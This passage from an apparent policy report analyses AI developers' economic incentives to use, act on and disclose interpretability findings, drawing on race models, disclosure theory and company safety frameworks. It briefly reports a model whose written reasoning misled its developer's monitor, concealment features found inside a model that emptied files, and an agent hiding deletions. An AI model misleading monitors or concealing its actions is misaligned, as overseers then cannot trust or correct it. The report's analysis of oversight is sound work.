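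Doubt about the evidence further weakens the company's motive to act. If the company thinks the audit has only an even chance of being right, its estimate of the risk rises to 4 per cent instead of 6, and the loss it expects to avoid falls from $10 million to $6 million. White-box evidence often leaves this kind of doubt, as it did in Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5.

The example overstates society's loss from the delay, because some of the lost sales would go to a rival whose customers would still get a model. It also treats *L* as fixed, although *L* depends on liability law and on whether anyone outside the company learns of the fault.

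### Probes as products

A developer can easily justify using probes, because they are cheap to run and can be added without retraining anything. Anthropic now uses a probe as the first stage of its screen for cyber misuse of Claude Fable 5, so Segerie's 2023 point that no leading model was known to use interpretability in production no longer holds. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind published research on such probes in 2026.

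A staged screen saves money because most requests are harmless. The probe checks every request and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful and that the classifier costs one cent per request. Running it on every request costs $10,000. If the probe catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, it passes on about 21,000, which cost about $210 to classify.

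Customers benefit too, because fewer harmless requests are blocked. If the full classifier wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests, it blocks almost 10,000 when used alone, but only about 200 when used behind the probe, if the two make errors independently. However, using the probe first means that 50 harmful requests never reach the better classifier.

Developers were already paying for this kind of screening. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers that read the model's inputs and outputs, and some other companies have built similar ones, according to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026). Developers therefore have a clear financial reason to use a probe that does part of the same job for less. They have a much weaker commercial reason to use interpretability to steer a model's behaviour.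 *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

The profit motive also favours probes that detect misuse by customers over probes that detect misconduct by the model, even though the technique is the same. When a customer asks for malware, the company can simply block the conversation. But if its own model deceives someone, blocking the conversation leaves the fault in place, and repairing it involves the costs of retraining and delay.

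### Research with a less certain return

A conflict between profit and safety can't fully explain Google DeepMind's turn away from complete reverse-engineering in 2025. A commercial manager would have good reason to prefer a probe that works this quarter, because full understanding of a model would take years and, once published, would help rivals as much as the company that paid for it. But the team cited its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic still uses them despite facing similar commercial pressures.

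A count of published papers gives a broader view of what companies choose to study. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and kept papers that appeared on a company's site or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. They then sorted each of the 80 papers into its best-fitting category.

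| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 |

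The researchers also asked how each kind of work would help a company's reputation, its readiness for regulation and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback comes first in the table and does well on usefulness because it makes chatbots much more helpful as well as less offensive. Interpretability comes second, although its commercial case is mixed. Customers hardly notice it, but it impresses the technical people a company wants to hire. It might help a company comply with future rules on explainable decisions, or it might lead regulators to introduce those rules sooner.

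Delaney and colleagues suggest that the amount of interpretability work may be due more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives that all the companies share. They attribute 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic. Their final count gives 19 papers instead of 17, perhaps because they corrected the dataset after a coding error, but 12 is a majority of either total.

They expected three neglected areas to stay neglected: safety by design, the safety of interacting AI systems, and model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it. Their reasons for the third also apply to interpretability. Such work could alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. It could also hurt the company in court after an accident, since proof that it knew of the danger would make it easier to call negligent. In the decision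 rule, a finding can therefore raise *L* merely by existing. A company that expects the repair to be expensive may save money by not looking for the fault.

The count measures publications rather than spending, and companies have good reasons to keep some safety work private, since publishing robustness research, for instance, could help attackers. The count also ends in mid-2024, before most of the cases in this report. Delaney and colleagues allowed that Anthropic might keep building model organisms against its apparent incentives, and it has done so at least once, when the natural language autoencoder team tested its tool on a model with a planted fault.

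Researchers respond to incentives too. Orgad and colleagues argue that the field does too little to reward work that leads to action, which they define as a decision people would not have made without the insight. Journals and conferences accept papers on the strength of a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for offering too little that anyone could act on. If findings seldom make repairs cheaper, these incentives are probably part of the reason, though a company can set different goals for its own staff.

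### Readable reasoning

In 2025, researchers from several rival developers issued a joint statement asking companies to keep models' written reasoning readable. This safeguard is easy to use because a second model can monitor the reasoning without access to activations. But the statement does not change companies' commercial incentives, which may one day favor less readable reasoning. If a new training method produced better answers but less readable reasoning, the first developer to adopt it would gain customers, and those that held out would lose some.

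OpenAI is still expanding this kind of monitoring, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists among the company's new precautions. But Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports on an essay in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write that models become harder to oversee as they grow more capable. They want the tests for passing the first threshold towards superhuman AI to focus on whether developers can still monitor the model.

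A model's readable reasoning can also be misleading. For example, Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. A developer that relies on such reasoning therefore has a growing practical reason to pay for a second check, such as white-box methods.

### Does interpretability also speed up capabilities?

One objection to paying for interpretability on safety grounds is that it may help developers build more powerful models. Orgad and colleagues list the design of model architectures among five areas where interpretability could be especially useful. Engineers now improve designs largely by trial and error, and knowing which choices matter would save them labour and computing power. Delaney and colleagues similarly argue that it is harder to improve a system one understands poorly. On this view, the commercial gain *G* may be large, but a company could get all of it without fixing any dangerous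 faults, and the next generation of models would arrive sooner.

Defenders of interpretability usually reply that it has hardly advanced capabilities yet. Orgad and colleagues cite an analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, who found that other researchers use interpretability papers mainly for their concepts and seldom credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. This finding supports the reply, but it is awkward for the field's defenders because it is also evidence that interpretability has done little in practice for safety.

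Interpretability may improve safety more than it speeds up gains in performance. Developers already have strong reasons to improve performance by any available method, so interpretability might speed them up only a little. They have fewer ways to find out why a model deceives people. Olah's early bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm seems to depend on this difference, which nobody has measured.

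### A race in which each team cuts corners

The cost of delay, *D*, is highest when a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

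Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At *e = 1*, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s × e*. But the team had a chance of *1/n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has added a risk of *ε* for nothing. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

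*s = μ / (en)*, up to the maximum of 1.

More rivals or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team would have to drop to *s − Δ* to overtake it, and winning would then be worth *s − Δ* to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s(1 − e)*. The two are equal when *s = Δ/e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

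There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* set at 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e = 1* | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e = 0.5* | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e = 1* | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in these examples. Teams that know nothing hedge, but a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always the safest of the three conditions, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill and enmity both matter little.

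*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* narrows this result. In its model, a small lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Teams cut corners when they learn that their rivals are close, and feel less pressure to do so when they learn that the gap is large. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are decisive. When small leads matter less, the drop in pressure is the stronger effect. The present market seems closer to this second case, since several companies sell competing models and replace them every few months, although a race to automate AI research could be more decisive.

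*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the prize for coming first is large, players will race however severe the catastrophe they risk. The catastrophe would strike all of them no matter who caused it, so holding back would not protect any of them. If that is right, a finding that only raises estimates of the damage would change little.

### Why knowledge of internals is different

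These results concern knowledge of capabilities, so they apply only partly to interpretability findings. The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that a team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real developers don't know this, and an interpretability finding can show a developer that its system is less safe than it had believed. The finding contains no information about how far ahead rivals are, so it gives the developer no new reason to hurry.

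A finding can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of making a system safer. The model can be extended to include this by setting each team's score to *c − ks*, where *k* is the competitive disadvantage from each unit of safety. When nobody knows any team's capability, the teams settle on *s = μ/(ken)*. With five teams, full enmity and *μ* at 2, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. This result requires all five teams to have the improved method, which is an argument for publishing it.

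The two kinds of knowledge overlap, however. A report that a rival has stopped training to fix a deceptive model also reveals something about the rival's schedule, and a detailed account of how a strong model works might help others catch up. Either disclosure would bring back the original problem. A developer could reduce it by publishing the method and the fault but not the model's design.

### Promises that depend on rivals

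Safety frameworks are a rough test of whether developers think in these terms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. A developer that stops loses the most when a rival carries on, and two leading developers address this problem in their policies.

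OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. This policy is more restrained than that of the teams in the race model, which cut their precautions as far as competition requires, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

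Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

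Anthropic wrote that its old policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It had also hoped that crossing a danger threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. It said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after a long laboratory trial. Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the protections the policy would eventually require looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

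The failed thresholds are a reason to doubt that interpretability will bring about coordination. Anthropic found tests of dangerous knowledge too ambiguous to make a strong case to outsiders, and those tests are easier to explain than the label on a sparse autoencoder feature.

The rewrite divides the company's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of July, an appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

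- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own systems, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it can.
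- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, though not necessarily by delaying.

The first commitment closely resembles the race model's result for public information, where the leader acts more safely the larger its lead. The second would be worth most if developers could verify each other's precautions, which evidence from inside models might eventually help them do. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The third favours cheap techniques such as probes over expensive ones such as retraining.

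In the policy's plan for models that could automate AI research, Anthropic intends to carry out systematic alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability, whatever other companies do. A more demanding standard, a strong argument that nobody has deliberately or accidentally trained dangerous goals into the models, is among the policy's recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company was therefore more willing to promise these assessments than to promise to withhold a model it could not vouch for.

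Competition was only part of the case for the rewrite. In the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite described pushing for it for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic did argue that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, but it added that this situation had not yet arisen. It also reserves the right to pause in cases the appendix does not cover. Even so, a promise that binds only when rivals are far behind or equally careful gives little protection in a close race, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

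### Why developers sometimes pay anyway

Both companies have since accepted delays that the simplest version of the race model would not predict. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources towards safety. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. According to Infobae, Altman and Brockman later described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage and complained that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

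According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, in November Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks, and it may extend the delay if progress is disappointing by January. The delay did not follow an incident. The company had already moved dozens of people from model development to security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100 to that work. Six weeks is long enough to matter in this market, though Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

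*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how responsible conduct can bring a commercial return. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In the decision rule, the loyalty of scarce engineers would count towards *G*.

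The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that a company that tries to improve its rivals' behaviour by leading the race also pushes them to move faster. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates mention a practice to seem a good fit, which would mislead other employers about how much it matters. A company can attract recruits only with practices they know about, so this incentive doesn't apply when the company keeps a repair, or a decision against one, private.

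Chris Olah, whose team produces many interpretability findings, said at the Vatican on 25 May that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, 2026). He named the need to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He said these will always influence the people inside, however sincere they are, so the technology needs informed critics who are free of those pressures. These critics must know that a fault exists before they can judge a developer's decision to fix it or leave it.

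## Would a company reveal bad news if no one required it?

Two economics papers from 1981 suggest that a company might disclose a fault even if no law required it to. In their argument, known as unravelling, outsiders treat silence as bad news, so every company except the very worst gains by disclosing. This is the best theoretical case for relying on voluntary disclosure, but it depends on conditions that evidence from inside AI models mostly fails to meet.

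### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Each box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If a box held three apples, the seller could truthfully label it "at least three" and charge more than for an unlabelled box, so a buyer can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven".

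The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose each company's model has a safety quality *q* between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The company knows *q* and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders reward the company, through sales, investment or goodwill, according to the quality they expect.

1. If every company keeps quiet, outsiders expect the average quality, 0.5.
2. Companies with a quality above 0.5 are worth more than that, so they publish.
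3. Outsiders realise that the silent companies all lie below 0.5 and average 0.25.
4. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 0.125.
5. This continues until only a company with a quality of 0 has no reason to speak.

These rounds don't have to take place, because a rational buyer can work out the end point at once. Grossman's proof supposes that two companies of different quality both stay silent. Outsiders would then pay both the same price, somewhere between their true values, so the better company could earn more by publishing.

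Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may withhold any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

On this reasoning, a law against lying is enough and a law that compels disclosure is unnecessary. Grossman thought a disclosure law could do harm, since a seller who fears lawsuits may hide the important facts among irrelevant ones. But he warned that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

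### Which conditions hold for model internals

| What the argument needs | Does it hold for findings from inside a model? |
|---|---|
| The company knows its quality | Partly. It may not have looked, and white-box evidence is often ambiguous |
| Outsiders know that the company knows | Rarely. They seldom see which behaviours its researchers examined |
| Outsiders can check what it publishes | Mostly not, without access to the model |
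| Publishing costs nothing | No. A finding can help rivals, attackers and opposing lawyers |
| Outsiders know what to ask about | Mostly not. Nobody has an agreed scale for concealment or unspoken doubt |
| The people who reward the company care about the fault | Partly. Much of the harm could fall on third parties |
| Outsiders treat silence as bad news | Doubtful, on the laboratory evidence |

Grossman noted that a buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask for them and draw conclusions from a refusal. But a house has so many possible defects that the buyer may not know what to ask, and he thought a disclosure law might be useful in that case. A language model with millions of features is much more like a house. No customer would have known to ask Anthropic whether a feature for guilt was active while Mythos Preview emptied some files.

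Even outsiders who know roughly what to ask can review only some of the evidence. In a second version of his model, Milgrom limits the buyer to a few pieces of data, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has ten independent test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and readers have time for three. If the developer shows the best three, they will average about 0.82, while all ten will average about 0.5. A sceptical reader can correct the overall impression by assuming that the seven missing results are all worse than the worst one shown, but still won't know which of them, if any, reveal a danger.

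A company that designs its own test has a further advantage. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who begin without information and can pay to produce some. It finds that sellers are likely to choose simple pass/fail tests, and that a planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard. For example, if quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the pass mark is 0.2, four-fifths of companies pass, and outsiders learn only that a passing company's quality is at least 0.2. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its model passed an interpretability audit and still tell outsiders very little.

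Grossman argues that when buyers can't verify a product's quality but can tell when it breaks down, the seller can demonstrate quality by promising to pay for any breakdowns. The promise costs less for a seller with a reliable product, and buyers treat anything short of a full warranty as a sign of low quality. A developer could promise compensation whenever its coding agent deleted files without permission, and it wouldn't have to publish any activations. But the result holds only if both sides can observe the breakdown and its probability depends only on the product's quality. Customers influence an agent's behaviour through their instructions and the access they grant, and they may never notice a deletion that the agent covers up.

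### When outsiders cannot tell whether the company looked

The condition that fails most clearly is that outsiders know what information the company has. Milgrom assumed that a buyer could verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested that later work drop this assumption. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. One explanation, now standard in the accounting literature, is that investors can't tell whether the manager has any information to disclose.

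To see how this works for an AI developer, suppose that a company has looked inside its model with probability *p*. If it hasn't looked, it has nothing to publish and no way to prove its ignorance. If it has looked, it publishes good results and stays silent about those below some threshold *t*. Outsiders therefore face two kinds of silent company:

- A share *1 − p* of all companies never looked. Their average quality is 1/2.
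- A share *p·t* looked and found something below *t*. Their average quality is *t/2*.

The average quality of all the silent companies is

*[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]*

This is what outsiders pay a silent company. A company that found a quality of exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it *t*, and staying silent. Setting the expression equal to *t* and multiplying out gives

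*(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2 = (1 − p)·t + p·t²*

and collecting the terms on one side gives

*p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0*

The solution between 0 and 1 is *t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))*.

| Probability that the company looked | Threshold below which it hides results | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
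| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When *p* is 0.5, companies that looked conceal 41 per cent of their results. Outsiders know this and are right on average, but they can't tell a company that found something alarming from one that never checked. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the accounting research, uses a simpler version in which outsiders don't revise *p* when a company says nothing. In this example, that would put the threshold at 0.33 instead of 0.41. The 0.41 figure is more accurate, because silence makes it more likely that the company never looked.

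Companies hide less as more of them examine their systems, but the change is slow. Even when nine in ten have done so, each of them hides any result in the bottom quarter of the scale, which is where the faults most likely to hurt people fall. Measuring disclosure by the share of findings published would therefore understate the problem.

The formula also implies that outsiders would suspect some companies more than others. They would assume a high *p* for a developer with a well-known interpretability team, so they would have good reason to worry if it published no results. They would have less reason to suspect a rival with no such team, and its silence would be worth nearly 0.5. If a company announced that it had audited a model but didn't give the results, *p* would rise to 1 for that model and the original pressure to publish would return. A company with bad results therefore has a reason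 not to disclose the audit either.

### When publishing is costly

Unravelling can also stop when everyone knows the company has a result. Verrecchia's model, first published in 1983, adds a fixed cost of disclosure, such as the damage from telling competitors something useful. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs *c*, a company exactly at the threshold *t* for publishing earns *t − c* if it publishes and *t/2*, the average quality of the companies below the threshold, if it stays silent. These are equal when *t = 2c*, so a cost of 0.1 hides the worst fifth of all results. Outsiders still think badly of a silent company, but they can no longer assume it is the worst.

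The kind of cost matters as well as its size. Verrecchia also describes a market with two producers, only one of which knows how strong demand will be. If the informed company reveals good news, its rival produces more and takes some of the profit. This cost is larger for better news and close to zero for the worst news, so nothing stops the unravelling and the informed company reveals everything. It would be better off if it could promise secrecy before learning about demand.

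A developer's costs of revealing a fault probably follow a different pattern. Writing up a finding so that outsiders can check it takes about the same work whatever the result, so that cost is fixed. Lawsuits, bad press and help to attackers are likely to cost more the worse the finding is. Suppose publishing costs 0.2 for the worst result and the cost falls steadily to zero for the best. The company then hides every result below about 0.29.

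A company also gains less from publishing if outsiders care little about safety. Let *w* be the share of the company's reward that depends on safety rather than on the model's speed or skill. The threshold in the fixed-cost example becomes *2c/w*. With a cost of 0.1, the company hides the bottom 20 per cent of results if its reward depends entirely on safety, and the bottom 80 per cent if safety accounts for only a quarter of the reward. The basic argument assumes that buyers themselves suffer from poor quality, which is less true of AI models than of apples.

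Theory does not firmly predict how competition between developers affects disclosure. Verrecchia reports that competition encourages disclosure in models of a company facing possible new entrants, but discourages it in models of companies already in the same market. Frontier developers face both situations. He also criticises the literature, including his own early work, for assuming that managers want to raise the company's current market value even when this harms its future. A developer about to raise money might well fit that assumption.

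### Would the company look at all?

So far the company has either looked or not, as if by chance. In practice it decides, and its decision depends partly on what it would have to do with the answer. Return to the example with *p* at 0.5, and suppose that nobody outside can see whether this particular company looks. If it does, it publishes any result above *t* and stays silent about the rest, which earns it on average

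*t × t + (1 − t²)/2 = (1 + t²)/2*

If the company doesn't look, it earns *t*, the price it gets when it discloses nothing. Looking adds *(1 − t)²/2*, or about 0.17, on average, because the company can disclose good results and stay silent about bad ones.

Now suppose that a law requires the company to publish every result, that everyone obeys, and that the company can't fix the problems it finds. Outsiders know that a silent company hasn't looked, so they pay it 0.5. A company that looks must publish whatever it finds, and it also earns 0.5 on average. The company therefore gains nothing on average by looking, and it won't look if doing so costs anything.

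*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) gives the strongest form of the paradox, that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory. The example helps to explain why. If outsiders believe that no company looks, silence is worth 0.5, and a company that looks in secret gains 0.125 on average by publishing only results above 0.5. As outsiders increasingly expect companies to look, silence is worth less and the gain from looking rises, to 0.29 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.5 when *p* is 1. If looking costs less than 0.125, every company that can look will do so, and unravelling then makes them all publish. This conclusion still requires disclosure to be free and checkable, and outsiders to be sceptical.

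In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) argue that, for any given amount of information, consumers are better off if companies must reveal it. But they also argue that companies gather more information when they may keep bad news to themselves, and that this effect could be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society overall.

Their argument is a serious objection to simply requiring developers to publish whatever their interpretability teams find. A company will almost certainly hear from customers if its model crashes, but it can easily avoid learning what the model represents internally by hiring fewer researchers or giving them other work. How much that would matter depends on whether the company can do anything useful with a bad result.

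### How a repair changes the answer

Suppose that a company can repair a faulty model, raising its quality to 0.8, but only after finding the fault. If the repair costs 0.5, the repaired model is worth 0.3 to the company after that cost. If the repair costs 0.2, the model is worth 0.6. The table keeps *p* at 0.5 and shows the value of looking for a fault, before subtracting the cost of looking.

| | Company must publish every result | Company may stay silent |
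|---|---|---|
| No repair possible | 0 | 0.17 |
| Expensive repair | 0.045; it repairs any quality below 0.3 | 0.17; it repairs nothing |
| Cheap repair | 0.18; it repairs any quality below 0.6 | 0.18; it repairs any quality below 0.6 |

The middle row is the most troubling. A company that may stay silent gains nearly four times as much from looking for faults, but it leaves every fault in place because silence earns it 0.41 and an expensive repair only 0.3. A company that must publish gains less from looking, but when it does look, it repairs the worst faults. If looking costs more than 0.045, the company that must publish won't look, and neither arrangement produces a safer model.

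In the last row, the two arrangements give the same result. Repairing and publishing now leaves a company better off than silence, so only companies that haven't looked for problems stay silent. A finding that makes repair cheaper can thus make disclosure more likely, since the company can announce a solution along with the problem. This is another reason to do research that traces faults to their causes.

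### How liability changes it

Legal liability can take the place of customers' suspicion. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, even if it was careful. If compensation is complete, customers will pay the same price however risky the model is. The company bears the full cost of poor quality, so it gains nothing by staying silent. In the example, looking is worth 0.045 with the expensive repair and 0.18 with the cheap one, whatever the disclosure rule, and the company makes the repair in both cases. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that strict liability leaves companies indifferent about revealing risks and makes mandatory and voluntary disclosure equivalent.

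That result holds only if victims can trace the harm to the model and the company can pay for it. Victims may not be able to trace a quiet act of sabotage, and the company may not be able to pay for a very large disaster. Strict liability also gives the company no reason to examine the model if it can't act on what it finds.

Under a negligence rule, the company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Polinsky and Shavell find that their original result still holds under this rule, so voluntary disclosure may again be better for society. When a company takes reasonable care, its customers bear the remaining risk, so they still want to know about it.

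A rule that punishes companies mainly for what they knew can discourage them from looking for faults. Suppose a court would charge a company an extra 0.2 for selling a model that it knew to be below 0.3. If the company must publish its results and has no way to repair the model, looking is now worth −0.06, because three companies in ten would find such a fault. If even the expensive repair were available, the company would fix the model and avoid the charge, and looking would again be worth 0.045. Such penalties are therefore most likely to discourage looking when researchers can detect a fault but not remove it. Anthropic was roughly in that position with the concealment features in Mythos Preview.

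A company may also gain from making its ignorance public. Verrecchia notes that in some models the best policy is to commit in advance never to become informed, because an informed manager would be tempted into costly disclosures. In the fixed-cost example with *c* at 0.1, a company known to have looked earns 0.42 on average, after paying to publish its better results. It would earn 0.5 if outsiders knew that it could not have looked. A developer that has never built an interpretability team has made something close to this commitment, even if unintentionally.

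### Do people treat silence as bad news?

All of these models assume that outsiders are suspicious enough of silence. Grossman stresses that his buyers need no past experience with the seller, because they can work out by logic alone why a seller would say nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked both sides to state their beliefs, to distinguish receivers who weren't suspicious from those who were but didn't act on it.

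Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Receivers acted on their beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out. Senders withheld information because they expected this leniency. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

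Even a few trusting outsiders let a company hide a fair amount of bad news. Suppose everyone knows that the company has looked and publishing is free, but a share *n* of outsiders assume that a silent company is average. The rest draw the right conclusion from its silence, and the company's reward is the average of what all outsiders would pay. The threshold is then *n/(1 + n)*. If a quarter of outsiders are trusting, the company hides the worst 20 per cent of results, and if half are, it hides the worst third.

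Laboratory participants may be less suspicious than professional investors or regulators, so the experiment can't show how much a developer could hide from those audiences. The finding about feedback is probably more useful for AI. People can learn to distrust silence if they regularly find out what was withheld. Buyers of apples find out when they open the box, but outsiders rarely learn what a developer's researchers saw in a model's activations and chose not to publish.

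## How well have AI companies disclosed voluntarily?

AI companies have voluntarily published a great deal about their models, but each company chooses what to report, when to report it and how to measure it. They have mostly promised governments documents, such as a report with each important model or a policy on dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can easily check whether a document exists, but they have a much harder time telling whether it includes the findings that matter, especially findings from studying the model's internals.

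### Late and missing reports

In 2023 leading developers, including Google and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". But in the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a "frontier" model, according to Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. When Google did publish its safety document, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

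Neither company clearly broke its promise. The promise sets no deadline, so some people argue that a late report still satisfies it, and a company can decide that a model isn't "significant" enough to count. But for several weeks customers were using Gemini 2.5 Pro while nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities or what any tests had found.

Companies did better with a later promise, made to governments around the Seoul summit of 2024, to publish safety frameworks. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, at the Paris summit of February 2025, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all just published one and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. None of the eight companies in METR's list of published frameworks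 that month was Chinese.

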